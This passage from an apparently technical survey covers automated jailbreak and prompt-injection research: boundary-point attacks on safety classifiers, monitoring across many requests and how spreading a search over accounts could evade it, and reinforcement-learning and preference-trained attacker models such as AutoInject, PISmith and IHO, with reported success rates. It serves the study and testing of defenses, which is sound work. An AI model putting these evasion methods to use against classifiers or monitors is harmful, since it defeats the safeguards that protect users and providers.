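| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

Simple follow-up prompting raised the two scores for Anthropic's system to 68% and 80.4%. The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, so they overstate what a single attempt would yield. Even so, triggers developed on very few questions worked on many others. The researchers don't know why the triggers transfer so well.

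As far as the researchers know, the attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* was the first fully automated one to find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and the first automated one to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from attacks written by people. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they knew of no earlier ones. The conference abstract includes only the claim about Constitutional Classifiers.

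The prices in the table make the attack look easier than it was. They don't include the months of research that went into the method. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a blog post about the work, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The attack also ran on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags. And the automation covers only the classifiers. To overcome the refusals of the models themselves, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that people had found. (They consider such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.)

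The method also assumes a deterministic classifier, and the researchers did not test it on highly random ones. After reproducing the attack, Anthropic found in a preliminary analysis that randomly switching between two similar classifiers may improve robustness, even though the attack can defeat each one individually. This fits the earlier evidence that noise mainly hinders attackers who must learn by querying the live system.

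### Better classifiers for single exchanges

Anthropic had meanwhile replaced its separate checks of prompts and answers, because human testers had learned to exploit the fact that neither check saw both. Some testers scattered the pieces of a request through harmless text and had the model reassemble them. Others had it answer in code words that were meaningless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

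The newest system in the study screens every exchange of prompt and answer with a linear probe, passes about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, and combines the two scores. It adds 3.5% as much computation as the original system did. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no jailbreak that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight target questions.

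One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate of any system in the study, but a single event is compatible with a true rate more than five times as high, which would exceed the original system's measured rate. Human testing is also weak evidence of how well a system resists automated search. All the testers together made less than a third as many attempts as *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* needed for one trigger. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the preceding version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paid testers had found none that answered all eight questions in detail.

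AISI's attack seems to have defeated an older version, since the trial of the new system began afterward, in December 2025. Anthropic's preliminary analysis suggested that probes may resist this type of attack better than classifiers that process text, and that training on successful triggers may help detect new ones.

In May 2026, however, Anthropic reported that the attack still worked on its deployed classifiers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the attack once, obtained 135 triggers, and combined them with 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier, depending on which of three Claude models it guarded. These figures may include exchanges in which the model itself refused, because they cover everything the classifier let through.

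The triggers also reduced the three models' accuracy on harmless biology and science questions by less than 5%. Some elaborate ciphers got past the classifier in 52% to 92% of cases, but they reduced accuracy by about a third. Zhu and colleagues suspect that triggers reduce accuracy less because a trigger leaves the question unaltered, so the model can ignore the trigger and answer normally. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

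### Monitoring across requests

The search for a trigger is much easier to notice than the finished trigger. AISI therefore recommends *batch-level monitoring*, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately. Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a service could treat many similar queries within a short time as fraud.

The flags are hard to avoid because they are part of the information the attacker needs. A yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely. If just 1% of the attacker's test inputs get blocked, each answer carries at most 0.08 bits. The attacker then needs about 12 times as many queries to collect the same amount of information, and the number of flags falls only to about a quarter.

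If the classifier blocks half the queries in a search of 660,000, the search produces 330,000 flags. The same volume of ordinary traffic would produce about 330, at the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured. If the provider closes every account after ten flags, the attacker needs 33,000 accounts. Spreading the search across that many accounts would defeat a monitor that looks at each account separately, but successive triggers share most of their text, which gives the provider another way to link them.

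However, some honest users raise more flags than others. Someone who works in biology may raise many, so a strict limit would lock out some legitimate researchers. The provider also has to catch the search while it is running, because a finished trigger works on new questions and raises few flags. If attackers can run the classifier on their own hardware, as with openly published filters, the provider never sees the search.

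Anthropic and OpenAI have developed countermeasures against the attack, according to AISI. Zhu and colleagues report evasion rates for single exchanges, which don't measure how well monitoring works. To test monitoring, an evaluator would have to run the whole search from ordinary accounts with bans enforced, and report how many queries and accounts it took before the attack succeeded or the provider stopped it.

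## Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning

In PAIR, TAP and the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues, a language model writes the triggers, but its weights never change, so its only information about a defense is in its prompt. Reinforcement learning instead updates the attacker model's weights using the results of its attempts, and each update makes triggers like the successful ones more likely.

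### The gradient stays inside the attacker

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the pipeline is the *environment*, a trigger is an *action*, the judge's verdict is the *reward*, and the attacker model is the *policy*, which gives every possible action a probability. Let $\pi_\phi(p \mid x, g)$ be the probability that an attacker model with weights $\phi$ writes trigger $p$ for a task $x$ and an attack goal $g$. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the pipeline and $r$ the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, training looks for the weights that maximize

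$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,g)\in D}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,g)}\Big[r\big(\mathcal{M}(x\oplus p),\,g\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of training cases and $x \oplus p$ is the task's text with the trigger inserted.

The weights $\phi$ affect only which triggers the attacker model writes. Given a trigger, the reward depends only on the pipeline and the judge. The attacker can therefore use the score-function gradient, with triggers in place of sampled answers. Training makes high-reward triggers more probable, rather than the target's harmful answers, so it requires access only to the attacker model's weights. It uses a single number from the pipeline per attempt, however many filters, rewriters and samplers produced that number.

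On the toy pipeline, the attacker model might write eight questions about mixing paint. If only the fourth makes the pipeline output the forbidden word, the update raises the probability of each token in that question, given the tokens before it. The attacker doesn't have to find out which step stopped the other seven. If the fourth question was a crossword clue, other crossword clues will probably become more likely too, because they share many patterns in the attacker model.

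### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most recent attackers of this kind use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and then checks whether an action did better or worse than predicted. GRPO saves the memory for that network by comparing actions with each other. For each training case, the attacker model writes a group of $K$ triggers, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$. The *advantage* of a trigger is

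$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training then minimizes

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon_c,\,1+\epsilon_c)\,A_i\big)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the trigger's current probability under the attacker model divided by its probability when the model generated it. At the start of an update, $\rho_i$ is 1 and the gradient of the first term is the score-function gradient weighted by the advantages.

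The attacker can save queries by taking several training steps on the same group of triggers, but with each step the group becomes less representative of what the attacker model would now write. Clipping limits the harm by limiting the incentive to change a trigger's probability. With $\epsilon_c = 0.2$, the loss stops rewarding increases once a successful trigger is 1.2 times as probable as before, and stops rewarding decreases once a failed trigger is 0.8 times as probable as before. This keeps one lucky trigger from dominating the policy.

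The last term penalizes the attacker model for differing from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the attacker from before training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two models give every trigger the same probability, and grows as their probabilities diverge. The penalty helps keep the triggers readable.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose a group of eight triggers contains no success. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, and the only remaining gradient comes from the penalty, which pulls the attacker model back toward where it started. With one success, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331. The successful trigger has an advantage of $0.875/0.331 \approx 2.65$ and each of the others has $-0.125/0.331 \approx -0.38$. (A group of eight successes teaches nothing either, but by then the attacker has little left to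 learn.)

Against a strong defense, nearly all groups contain no successful trigger. If each trigger succeeds with probability 1%, a group of eight contains at least one success only $1-0.99^8 \approx 8\%$ of the time. The attacker then needs about 100 queries for each group it can learn from, or about 1,000 if the success rate is 0.1%.

Larger groups help somewhat. If only one of the $K$ triggers in a group succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{K-1}$, or 5.57 in a group of 32. Splitting the same 32 queries into four groups of eight would find successes just as often, but a lone success would have about half the weight in the update, since the other three groups would contribute nothing.

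People who train models on mathematics can avoid this *sparse reward* problem by starting with easier exercises. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker usually can't, because the defense determines how hard the task is. Another common fix is to discard groups whose rewards are all the same and draw new ones, but against a strong defense this would discard almost the entire batch.

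### Scores for failed attempts

If failed attempts get different scores, the attacker can still learn from a group with no successes. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice et al., 2026) compares a dense reward of this type with a sparse one. The attacker is a small network that picks one of GPTFuzzer's five operations at each step, such as shortening a template or merging two, and a separate language model carries out the operation. The dense reward is the average embedding similarity between the target's answers and reference answers from a model without safety training. The sparse reward is 1 if the similarity exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

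The table shows success rates against four small open models without any filters. "No attack" means sending the harmful requests unchanged.

| Target | No attack | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14% | 32% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16% | 63% | 46% |
| Tiny-aya | 39% | 59% | 49% |

The dense reward did slightly better on the two Llama models, where the confidence intervals overlap, and clearly worse on the other two. It did better in every combination when the researchers put a safety classifier before and after the model. This is consistent with the filters making successes rarer, since a sparse reward gives the attacker a signal only when it succeeds. When successes are common, a dense reward can mislead the attacker. On the toy pipeline, for example, an answer about lavender and grapes would be similar in meaning to the desired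 one without containing the word. A simpler explanation for the sparse reward's better results is that it was nearly identical to the study's final measure, which counted an answer as a success if its similarity was at least 0.7 and it contained no refusal words.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also varied the number of rewrites per attempt from 5 to 50. Longer sequences give the attacker more chances to succeed, but make it harder to tell which rewrite was responsible. The longer sequences helped on the Llama models, hurt on Qwen and made no difference on Tiny-aya. The abstract's claim that dense rewards and longer sequences are the main drivers of success is therefore stronger than these results support. Doubling the number of operations to ten also made the attacker worse, probably because it had more to explore with the same training, although it could have ignored the new operations.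 The similarity measure also adds uncertainty, since some of the reference answers may be refusals.

### AutoInject: comparing each trigger with the best so far

In prompt injection, a single number such as the probability of a compliant opening says little about progress. The agent has to call a particular tool with the right arguments, and a more compliant agent may still send the email to the wrong address. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, therefore ask a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare each new trigger with the best one so far. The probability it assigns to "the new one is better" becomes part of the reward of their attack, AutoInject:

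$$R = \alpha\, r^{\text{sec}} + \beta\, r^{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r^{\text{pref}}$$

The *security* score $r^{\text{sec}}$ records whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, the *utility* score $r^{\text{util}}$ records whether it also completed the user's task, and $r^{\text{pref}}$ is the comparison. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed also wants the user's task to succeed. An outsider normally can't observe whether it did, but a developer testing an agent can. The attack also works without the utility score.

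Suppose four triggers fail in the same way and get comparison scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Their advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, so the attacker still gets a training signal. The weight $\gamma$ has almost no effect here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. As long as every trigger fails, the comparison scores alone determine the update, and the comparison model produces them without access to the target's responses. The attack therefore depends on whether that model has accurate general knowledge of what persuades language models.

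AutoInject's attacker model is small (1.5 billion parameters) and writes only the suffix to a fixed instruction. AutoInject trains it separately on each pair of user task and attacker's task, with at most 260 queries per pair. On the 949 pairs in AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded 58% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% against GPT-4.1-nano and 11% against GPT-5-nano. The best of AgentDojo's fixed templates succeeded 24%, 20% and 2% of the time against the same models. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, on a selection of the hardest tasks, AutoInject succeeded 22% of the time and the best template 3%.

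Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which were easier than the rest of the benchmark:

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without the comparison score | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without updating the weights | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

On the weaker target, an untrained attacker model that kept trying succeeded 90% of the time, so reinforcement learning could add little. On GPT-5-nano, training and the comparison score together doubled the success rate. The comparison score raised the success rate by 2 percentage points without training and 12 with it, which suggests that its main use is to give GRPO a training signal.

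AutoInject also did better than the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues on these tasks, by 37% to 14% on GPT-5-nano. But Chen and colleagues had to reimplement the search, and they gave it the same small model to write its triggers. The original search used Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 queries, so the comparison is better evidence that training helps a small model write triggers than that AutoInject is the stronger attack. The two methods did about equally well on two open models with 4 billion parameters.

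Some other AutoInject results also need careful interpretation. Agents often completed more user tasks under attack than without one. On GPT-5-nano, they completed 90% compared with 80%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the utility score in the reward. Selection probably also contributes, because the attack can keep the best of up to 260 attempts, while an ordinary user makes only one. One nonsense word recurred in triggers that worked on up to 70 pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash. It came from examples in the attacker model's prompt, so this part of the attack began as a human-written idea, which training then spread.

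### RL-Hammer: practicing on an easier target

An attacker that can't make the defense easier to beat can still add an easier target. RL-Hammer (Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains one attacker model against a defended and an undefended target together. The attacker model succeeds against the undefended target from the beginning, and it can learn from those successes until it starts to succeed against the defended one. Chen and colleagues object that an outside attacker may not be able to add a weaker model to the system, but an evaluator can easily do so.

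When Yin and colleagues reran RL-Hammer against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller version of the model that resists injections, an average of 48% of its triggers succeeded across 13 sets of tasks. Plain GRPO with the same attacker model and training data reached 5%. On InjecAgent, which tests a single decision by the agent about a tool call, the figures were 98% and 6%. RL-Hammer did badly when the user's request left little room for extra output, succeeding 1% of the time on one set of questions that told the model to give only the answer. Yin and colleagues suspect that an attacker learns different things from an undefended model than from a strongly defended one, because a trigger that works on the first may be useless on the second.

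The tasks an attacker model trains on also limit it. Chen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer against GPT-5-nano on 114 AgentDojo banking tasks, with a budget of 3,900 queries, then tested it on eight tasks from all four areas of the benchmark. It succeeded on two, both banking tasks. Triggers from AutoInject succeeded less often than RL-Hammer's on GPT-5-nano (10% compared with 25%) but more often on most other models (48% compared with 25% on GPT-4o-mini, for example). Both reruns of RL-Hammer come from researchers proposing a rival method, so it may do better when run by people with more experience using it.

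### PISmith: changing the algorithm

Yin and colleagues keep the yes-or-no reward and the single hard target but change GRPO itself. They found that plain GRPO fails in two ways. The first is *entropy collapse*. Entropy measures how unpredictable the attacker model's next token is. If only a few triggers succeed, training reinforces their exact wording, and the attacker model starts writing nearly the same trigger every time. The triggers in a group then tend to get the same reward, so the advantages vanish and the search stops before finding a trigger that works broadly.

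The penalty in GRPO's loss should in theory prevent this, since

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi_\phi)+H(\pi_\phi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

and minimizing the first term on the right means raising the entropy $H(\pi_\phi)$. But the second term ties the attacker model to its untrained self. PISmith drops that term and keeps the entropy, with two restrictions. The bonus for entropy applies only below a cap, for example 0.5, because an unlimited bonus would turn the triggers into random tokens. And the bonus is largest when the mean reward is near zero and shrinks as the attacker starts to succeed.

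The second failure, according to Yin and colleagues, is that the many failures in a group drown out the rare success. PISmith therefore multiplies the advantage of each successful trigger by

$$\gamma(\bar{r}) = 1+(\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar{r}}{\tau} \quad\text{if } \bar{r}<\tau$$

and by 1 otherwise. If $\gamma_{\max}=5$ and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.25, one success among eight gets a factor of 3, and its advantage rises from 2.65 to 7.94. "Drown out" is a little strong, since the seven failures of −0.38 each only just balance the success in plain GRPO. But a failed trigger shows the attacker model one of countless ways to fail, while a successful one shows it something to copy, so there is a good case for weighting them differently.

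The attacker model has 4 billion parameters and trained on just 100 cases from one set of questions. Yin and colleagues report how often a single trigger succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-8B, averaged over the same 13 sets of tasks:

| Attack | Success per trigger |
|---|---|
| TAP | 11% |
| PAIR | 16% |
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% |
| PISmith without the extra weight for successes | 57% |
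| PISmith | 87% |

With ten triggers per case, PISmith's success rate was nearly 100%. The extra weight on successful attacks has almost no effect on its own, because it only helps once some attacks succeed. Most of the gain comes from keeping the attacker model's outputs varied long enough to find attacks that work.

Plain GRPO did worse here than PAIR, which needs no training. An evaluator who tried only these two would have concluded that the defense was fairly strong and that reinforcement learning was no threat to it. With the same target, attacker model and training cases, attack success ranged from 5% to 87%, depending on details of the algorithm.

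Training data matters in a similar way. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, an attacker model that had trained on the office tasks succeeded with 24% of its triggers, and with at least one of ten in 38% of cases. After Yin and colleagues added tasks from a second benchmark, the figures rose to 52% and 75%. The first result therefore reflected the attacker's narrow training as well as the target's resistance. (The test covers the whole of AgentDojo, including the office tasks, so these rates are partly for familiar cases.)

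They also attacked seven filters and prompting defenses placed around an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model. None kept the attack success rate low while remaining highly useful when there was no attack. The defenses that resisted attacks also tended to damage harmless text.

### Five tries per session

Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack deals with sparse rewards by giving the attacker model five rounds per session and using the best score as the session's reward. In each round, the attacker model sends a trigger, receives the target's response and a score, reflects on them, and writes a new trigger. The attack runs 32 sessions for each case and applies GRPO across them.

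If every round had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 28% in 32 single attempts and 80% in 32 sessions of five rounds. The sessions also use five times as many queries, 160 per case for one update. The benefit should be larger in practice, because the attacker can use what it learns in earlier rounds, and a failed experiment is not penalized when only the best score is taken.

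For two jailbreak defenses, RPO and circuit breakers, the score combined a safety classifier's grade with the probability that the target assigned to the desired harmful text, instead of recording only success or failure. Including that probability makes the search much easier, but it requires token probabilities, which many services don't provide.

Nasr and colleagues also helped the attacker by using a proprietary base model without safety training, which had not been trained to refuse to write attacks. They put the methodology section of the defense's paper in its prompt, following the principle that an attacker knows how the system works.

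The attack succeeded on 98% of HarmBench's requests against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, a training method that teaches models to separate instructions from data. The triggers were readable prose. One that worked against RPO presented the request as material for a novel, and many of those used against StruQ imitated messages from the system's operator. Since a trigger can score well without succeeding, the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

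These results show that the defenses fail, but not how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the study doesn't compare the trained attacker model with an untrained one given the same five rounds and the same description of the defense. On the weaker target in Chen and colleagues' test, such an untrained attacker was nearly as good as the trained one. Yin and colleagues also note that the code and some technical details are not public, which makes the attack hard to repeat.

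Against most defenses, the attacker's score rose gradually during training, but against Data Sentinel it stayed low for a while and then jumped once the attacker had found a few triggers that partly worked. An evaluator who stopped training before the jump would have reported that the defense was robust.

### Developers who attack their own products

A company that trains an attacker against its own product has the advantages these studies had to assume. It can read the agent's reasoning and tool calls, attack without having its accounts banned, and change the target between rounds. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker that it trains by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser.

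OpenAI's GPT-Red, presented in 2026, goes further by training the attacker and a population of defending models at the same time, according to a summary by Yin and colleagues. The attacker earns a reward for a successful injection, and a defender earns one for resisting the injection and completing its original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could earn its reward by refusing everything. Training both sides together should also ease the sparse-reward problem, because the defenders are weak enough at first for the attacker to succeed early, and they become harder to attack only as the attacker improves.

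OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 and reports that the model failed several times less often than its predecessor on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injections, with no measurable loss of general ability. These results come from OpenAI's own test of its own model. A model trained against one attacker may have learned to resist only the kinds of attack that attacker tends to use. Training a new attacker from scratch against the finished model would test for this.

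### A defense tested by trained attackers

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, ran this kind of test on models that reason at length before they answer. *Activation Consistency Training* (ACT) uses pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an attack wrapped around it or planted in it. The two prompts end with the same few tokens, about six, which mark the end of the user's turn and the beginning of the model's. At these positions, training makes the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt match those of the original model on the clean one:

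$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(p_{\text{wrapped}})_{\ell,t}-h_{\text{init}}(p_{\text{clean}})_{\ell,t}\big\|^2$$

The sums run over all layers $\ell$ and all shared positions $t$. In the toy example, the clean prompt might be a direct request to say the forbidden word, and the wrapped prompt might be a request for it as a crossword answer. If the model is in the same internal state just before answering either prompt, it should refuse both. For prompt injection, the clean prompt is the user's task without the planted text, so the model should do the task as if that text weren't there.

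Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker model with GRPO against each target. For prompt injection, they adapted AutoInject. The attacker wrote about 19,200 suffixes, in groups of 16, to make the target's answer begin with "Hacked". A case counted as broken if any of eight suffixes worked. For jailbreaks, they used a larger attacker model in five-round sessions and rewarded the best score in each session, as Nasr and colleagues had done. That attacker made about 1,800 attempts in training and 40 on each test request. The table shows the share of cases broken, with ACT trained separately for each threat. The last column gives the average success rate of fixed injection templates on the same benchmark.

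| Model | Jailbreak, no defense | Jailbreak, ACT | Injection, no defense | Injection, ACT | Fixed injections, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 100% | 63% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 96% | 59% | 0.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 91% | 50% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 100% | 37% | 39% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 100% | 96% | 2% |

ACT resisted the jailbreak attackers well on every model except Gemma. Another version of the training, which teaches the model to give the same output on both prompts, let through 30% of attacks on Qwen3-8B and 57% on Gemma. ACT also reduced prompt injection on four models, but attacks on them still succeeded in between a third and two thirds of cases. It gave Gemma practically no protection against prompt injection, although Gemma had appeared almost immune in tests with fixed templates.

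Against GPT-OSS-20B, fixed templates succeeded 39% of the time on average, while the trained attacker broke only 37% of cases with eight tries each. A trained attacker doesn't always find the worst case, so its success rate here isn't an upper limit on how vulnerable the model is.

The same doubt applies to the zeros in the jailbreak column. Shah and colleagues used standard GRPO without PISmith's changes, so a defended model that refused everything at first would have given the attacker no successes to learn from. The budget of 1,800 attempts is also small, about the number that AutoInject may use on seven pairs of tasks.

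Some evidence for ACT doesn't depend on how well an attacker learns. Shah and colleagues took jailbreaks that had worked on the undefended model, copied that model's compliant reasoning into the defended model, and let the defended model write only the final answer. Models with ACT refused at least 98% of the time, while most models with output training followed the planted reasoning. The decision to refuse seems to form before the reasoning starts, at the tokens where ACT was applied. That gives an attacker fewer places to intervene, though the test used existing jailbreaks rather than new ones.

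The jailbreak protection lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers who can compute gradients through the defended model, and they say such attacks might get around the protection. They dropped AutoInject's comparison score from their injection attacker because successes were frequent enough by about step 200, and before that the score had rewarded suffixes for being different rather than effective. Handwritten examples in plain language were a better starting point than AutoInject's published gibberish suffixes, which Shah and colleagues had trouble reproducing. Readable handwritten injections already succeeded 82% to 88% of the time on the same targets, so the attacker model had successes to learn from at the start of training.

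## Attacker models trained from preferences and reused

Group Relative Policy Optimization needs new triggers throughout training, and each one takes a query to the target. An attacker can use fewer queries by collecting a large batch of attempts, having a judge score them, and training on the same batch many times. Each training example is a pair of prompts for the same goal, one of which scored higher. The trained attacker model can also write prompts for new goals and new targets, so one training run can be used for all of them.

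### Direct Preference Optimization

The usual way to train on such pairs was designed for making models more helpful. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a standard aim of reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model $\pi_0$. If $r(p)$ is the reward for text $p$ and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away, the ideal model is

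$$\pi^*(p) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(p)\,\exp\big(r(p)/\beta\big)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would take a sum over all possible texts, but it cancels in comparisons. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(p) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(p)}{\pi_0(p)} + \beta\log Z$, so the difference between two rewards doesn't contain $Z$. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the chance of preferring one text to another is $\sigma$ of this difference, where $\sigma$ is the smooth curve from 0 to 1. They can then train the model directly on pairs, with no separate model of the reward:

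$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(p^+)}{\pi_0(p^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\phi(p^-)}{\pi_0(p^-)}\right]\right)\right]$$

Here $p^+$ is the better text and $p^-$ is the worse one. Each inner logarithm measures how much training has changed the probability of that text. The loss falls as the better text becomes more probable relative to the worse one, and $\beta$ determines how large this relative increase must be for the loss to become small.

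Suppose the toy pipeline answered a crossword question with "violet" and refused a direct question, so the judge prefers the crossword question. Before training, the attacker model is identical to the reference, so both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Training then makes the crossword question 20 times as probable and the direct question a twentieth as probable, so the logarithms are 3.0 and −3.0. (A 32-token prompt becomes about 20 times as probable if each token becomes just 10% more probable.) With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is now $-\log\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.44$. With $\beta=0.5$, the same change gives $\sigma(3.0) \approx 0.95$, so further training on this pair changes the model little, and the model stays closer to the reference.

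The gradient raises the probability of the better text and lowers that of the worse one, weighted by $\beta$ times one minus the value of $\sigma$. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls from 0.05 to about 0.035. Pairs the model ranks wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

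*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* turns this loss into an attack called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). The paper dates from June 2026, and the figures here come from its revised version. IHO repeats four steps for up to six cycles:

1. The attacker model writes 15,360 prompts for 60 harmful goals, or about 256 per goal.
2. The target answers them, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1.
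3. For each goal, the attack pairs the best 3% of prompts with the worst 3%, and leaves out any "best" prompt that scored below 0.35. This gives at most about eight pairs per goal.
4. The attacker model trains on the pairs until the average score of its new prompts stops improving.

Like reinforcement learning, the attack needs only the target's answers. The judge has to give graded scores because yes-or-no verdicts would provide no pairs for goals that the attacker hasn't yet achieved. Even with graded scores, if every prompt for a goal scores below 0.35, that goal contributes nothing to that cycle, and the attacker can improve on it only by learning from other goals.

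The attacker is LLaDA-8B, a *diffusion language model*. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in gradually, using the text on both sides, whereas most language models write from left to right. On the toy pipeline, an attacker could write 32 blanks followed by an answer that names the color, and let the model fill in a question that would lead to that answer. An attack from 2025 called Inpainting does this without any training, and IHO starts from it. This approach doesn't need the handwritten instructions that PAIR and TAP use to tell the attacker model how to attack. The loss requires the probability of a whole prompt, which a diffusion model doesn't directly provide, so IHO hides some of the prompt's tokens and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives them.

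The designers tested many of these choices separately, mostly in short runs with a single goal and one cycle. The attacker learned more from a few good pairs than from many mediocre ones. Results were best when about 2% of the prompts served as good examples, and got worse above 5%. Having more than 128 attempts to choose from helped little. Within a cycle, the attacker stopped improving after about 120 passes through the data, so IHO then collects new attempts. Prompts of 64 tokens worked no better than prompts of 32, but took almost three times as long to generate.

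The same training also works without the diffusion model. It improved PAIR's attacker model on every target tested except one protected by circuit breakers. On that target, the judge's average score for the training goals rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but too few answers reached the study's success threshold of 0.8. The researchers suspect that the attacker learned to ask for less harmful information, which the target provided more often.

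### Results on familiar and new goals

The table compares IHO with the best of seven other attacks or variants on each target. Every attack had 512 attempts per goal, except the usual version of PAIR, which had fewer. IHO trained one attacker model per target on 60 training goals, and the researchers also tested each attacker on 40 new ones. The detector is an open safety classifier that checks prompts and answers and replaces harmful answers with a fixed refusal. The last two rows show models trained to withstand perturbations of their internal activations (latent) or embeddings (continuous).

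| Target | IHO, training goals | Best other attack | IHO, new goals | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88% | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 92% | 97% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | 55% | 38% | 65% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 73% | 80% | 72% |
| Circuit breakers | 62% | 32% | 72% | 25% |
| Circuit breakers with detector | 35% | 13% | 57% | 20% |
| Latent adversarial training | 55% | 22% | 45% | 38% |
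| Continuous adversarial training | 57% | 42% | 53% | 45% |

On undefended models, IHO performed about as well as Jailbreak-R1, the strongest rival overall, and slightly worse on the training goals for Qwen2.5-7B. Its advantage was largest against circuit breakers. It also succeeded on new goals, so it learned more than answers to 60 particular requests. The researchers attribute part of the higher success rates on new goals to those goals being easier, and with only 40 of them, each one changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

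The equal budget of 512 attempts excludes training queries. IHO's six training cycles use about 92,000 queries, or 1,536 for each training goal, so on those goals IHO had four times as many queries in total as its rivals. None of the training queries were for the new goals, but IHO had still trained against the same target. Jailbreak-R1 ran as published, without training on any of these targets. The table is therefore a fair test of what a defender might face, but not of the two training methods, because only IHO adapted to the target.

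The size of IHO's lead over Inpainting also depends on the judge. IHO trained on scores from StrongREJECT, which also judged the results in the table. With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, IHO's lead on new goals against circuit breakers shrank from 47 percentage points to 10 (60% compared with 50%). On the two adversarially trained models, it remained at 20 and 25 points. A human check also lowered the success rates, but IHO still did better than Inpainting.

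### Reuse on other models

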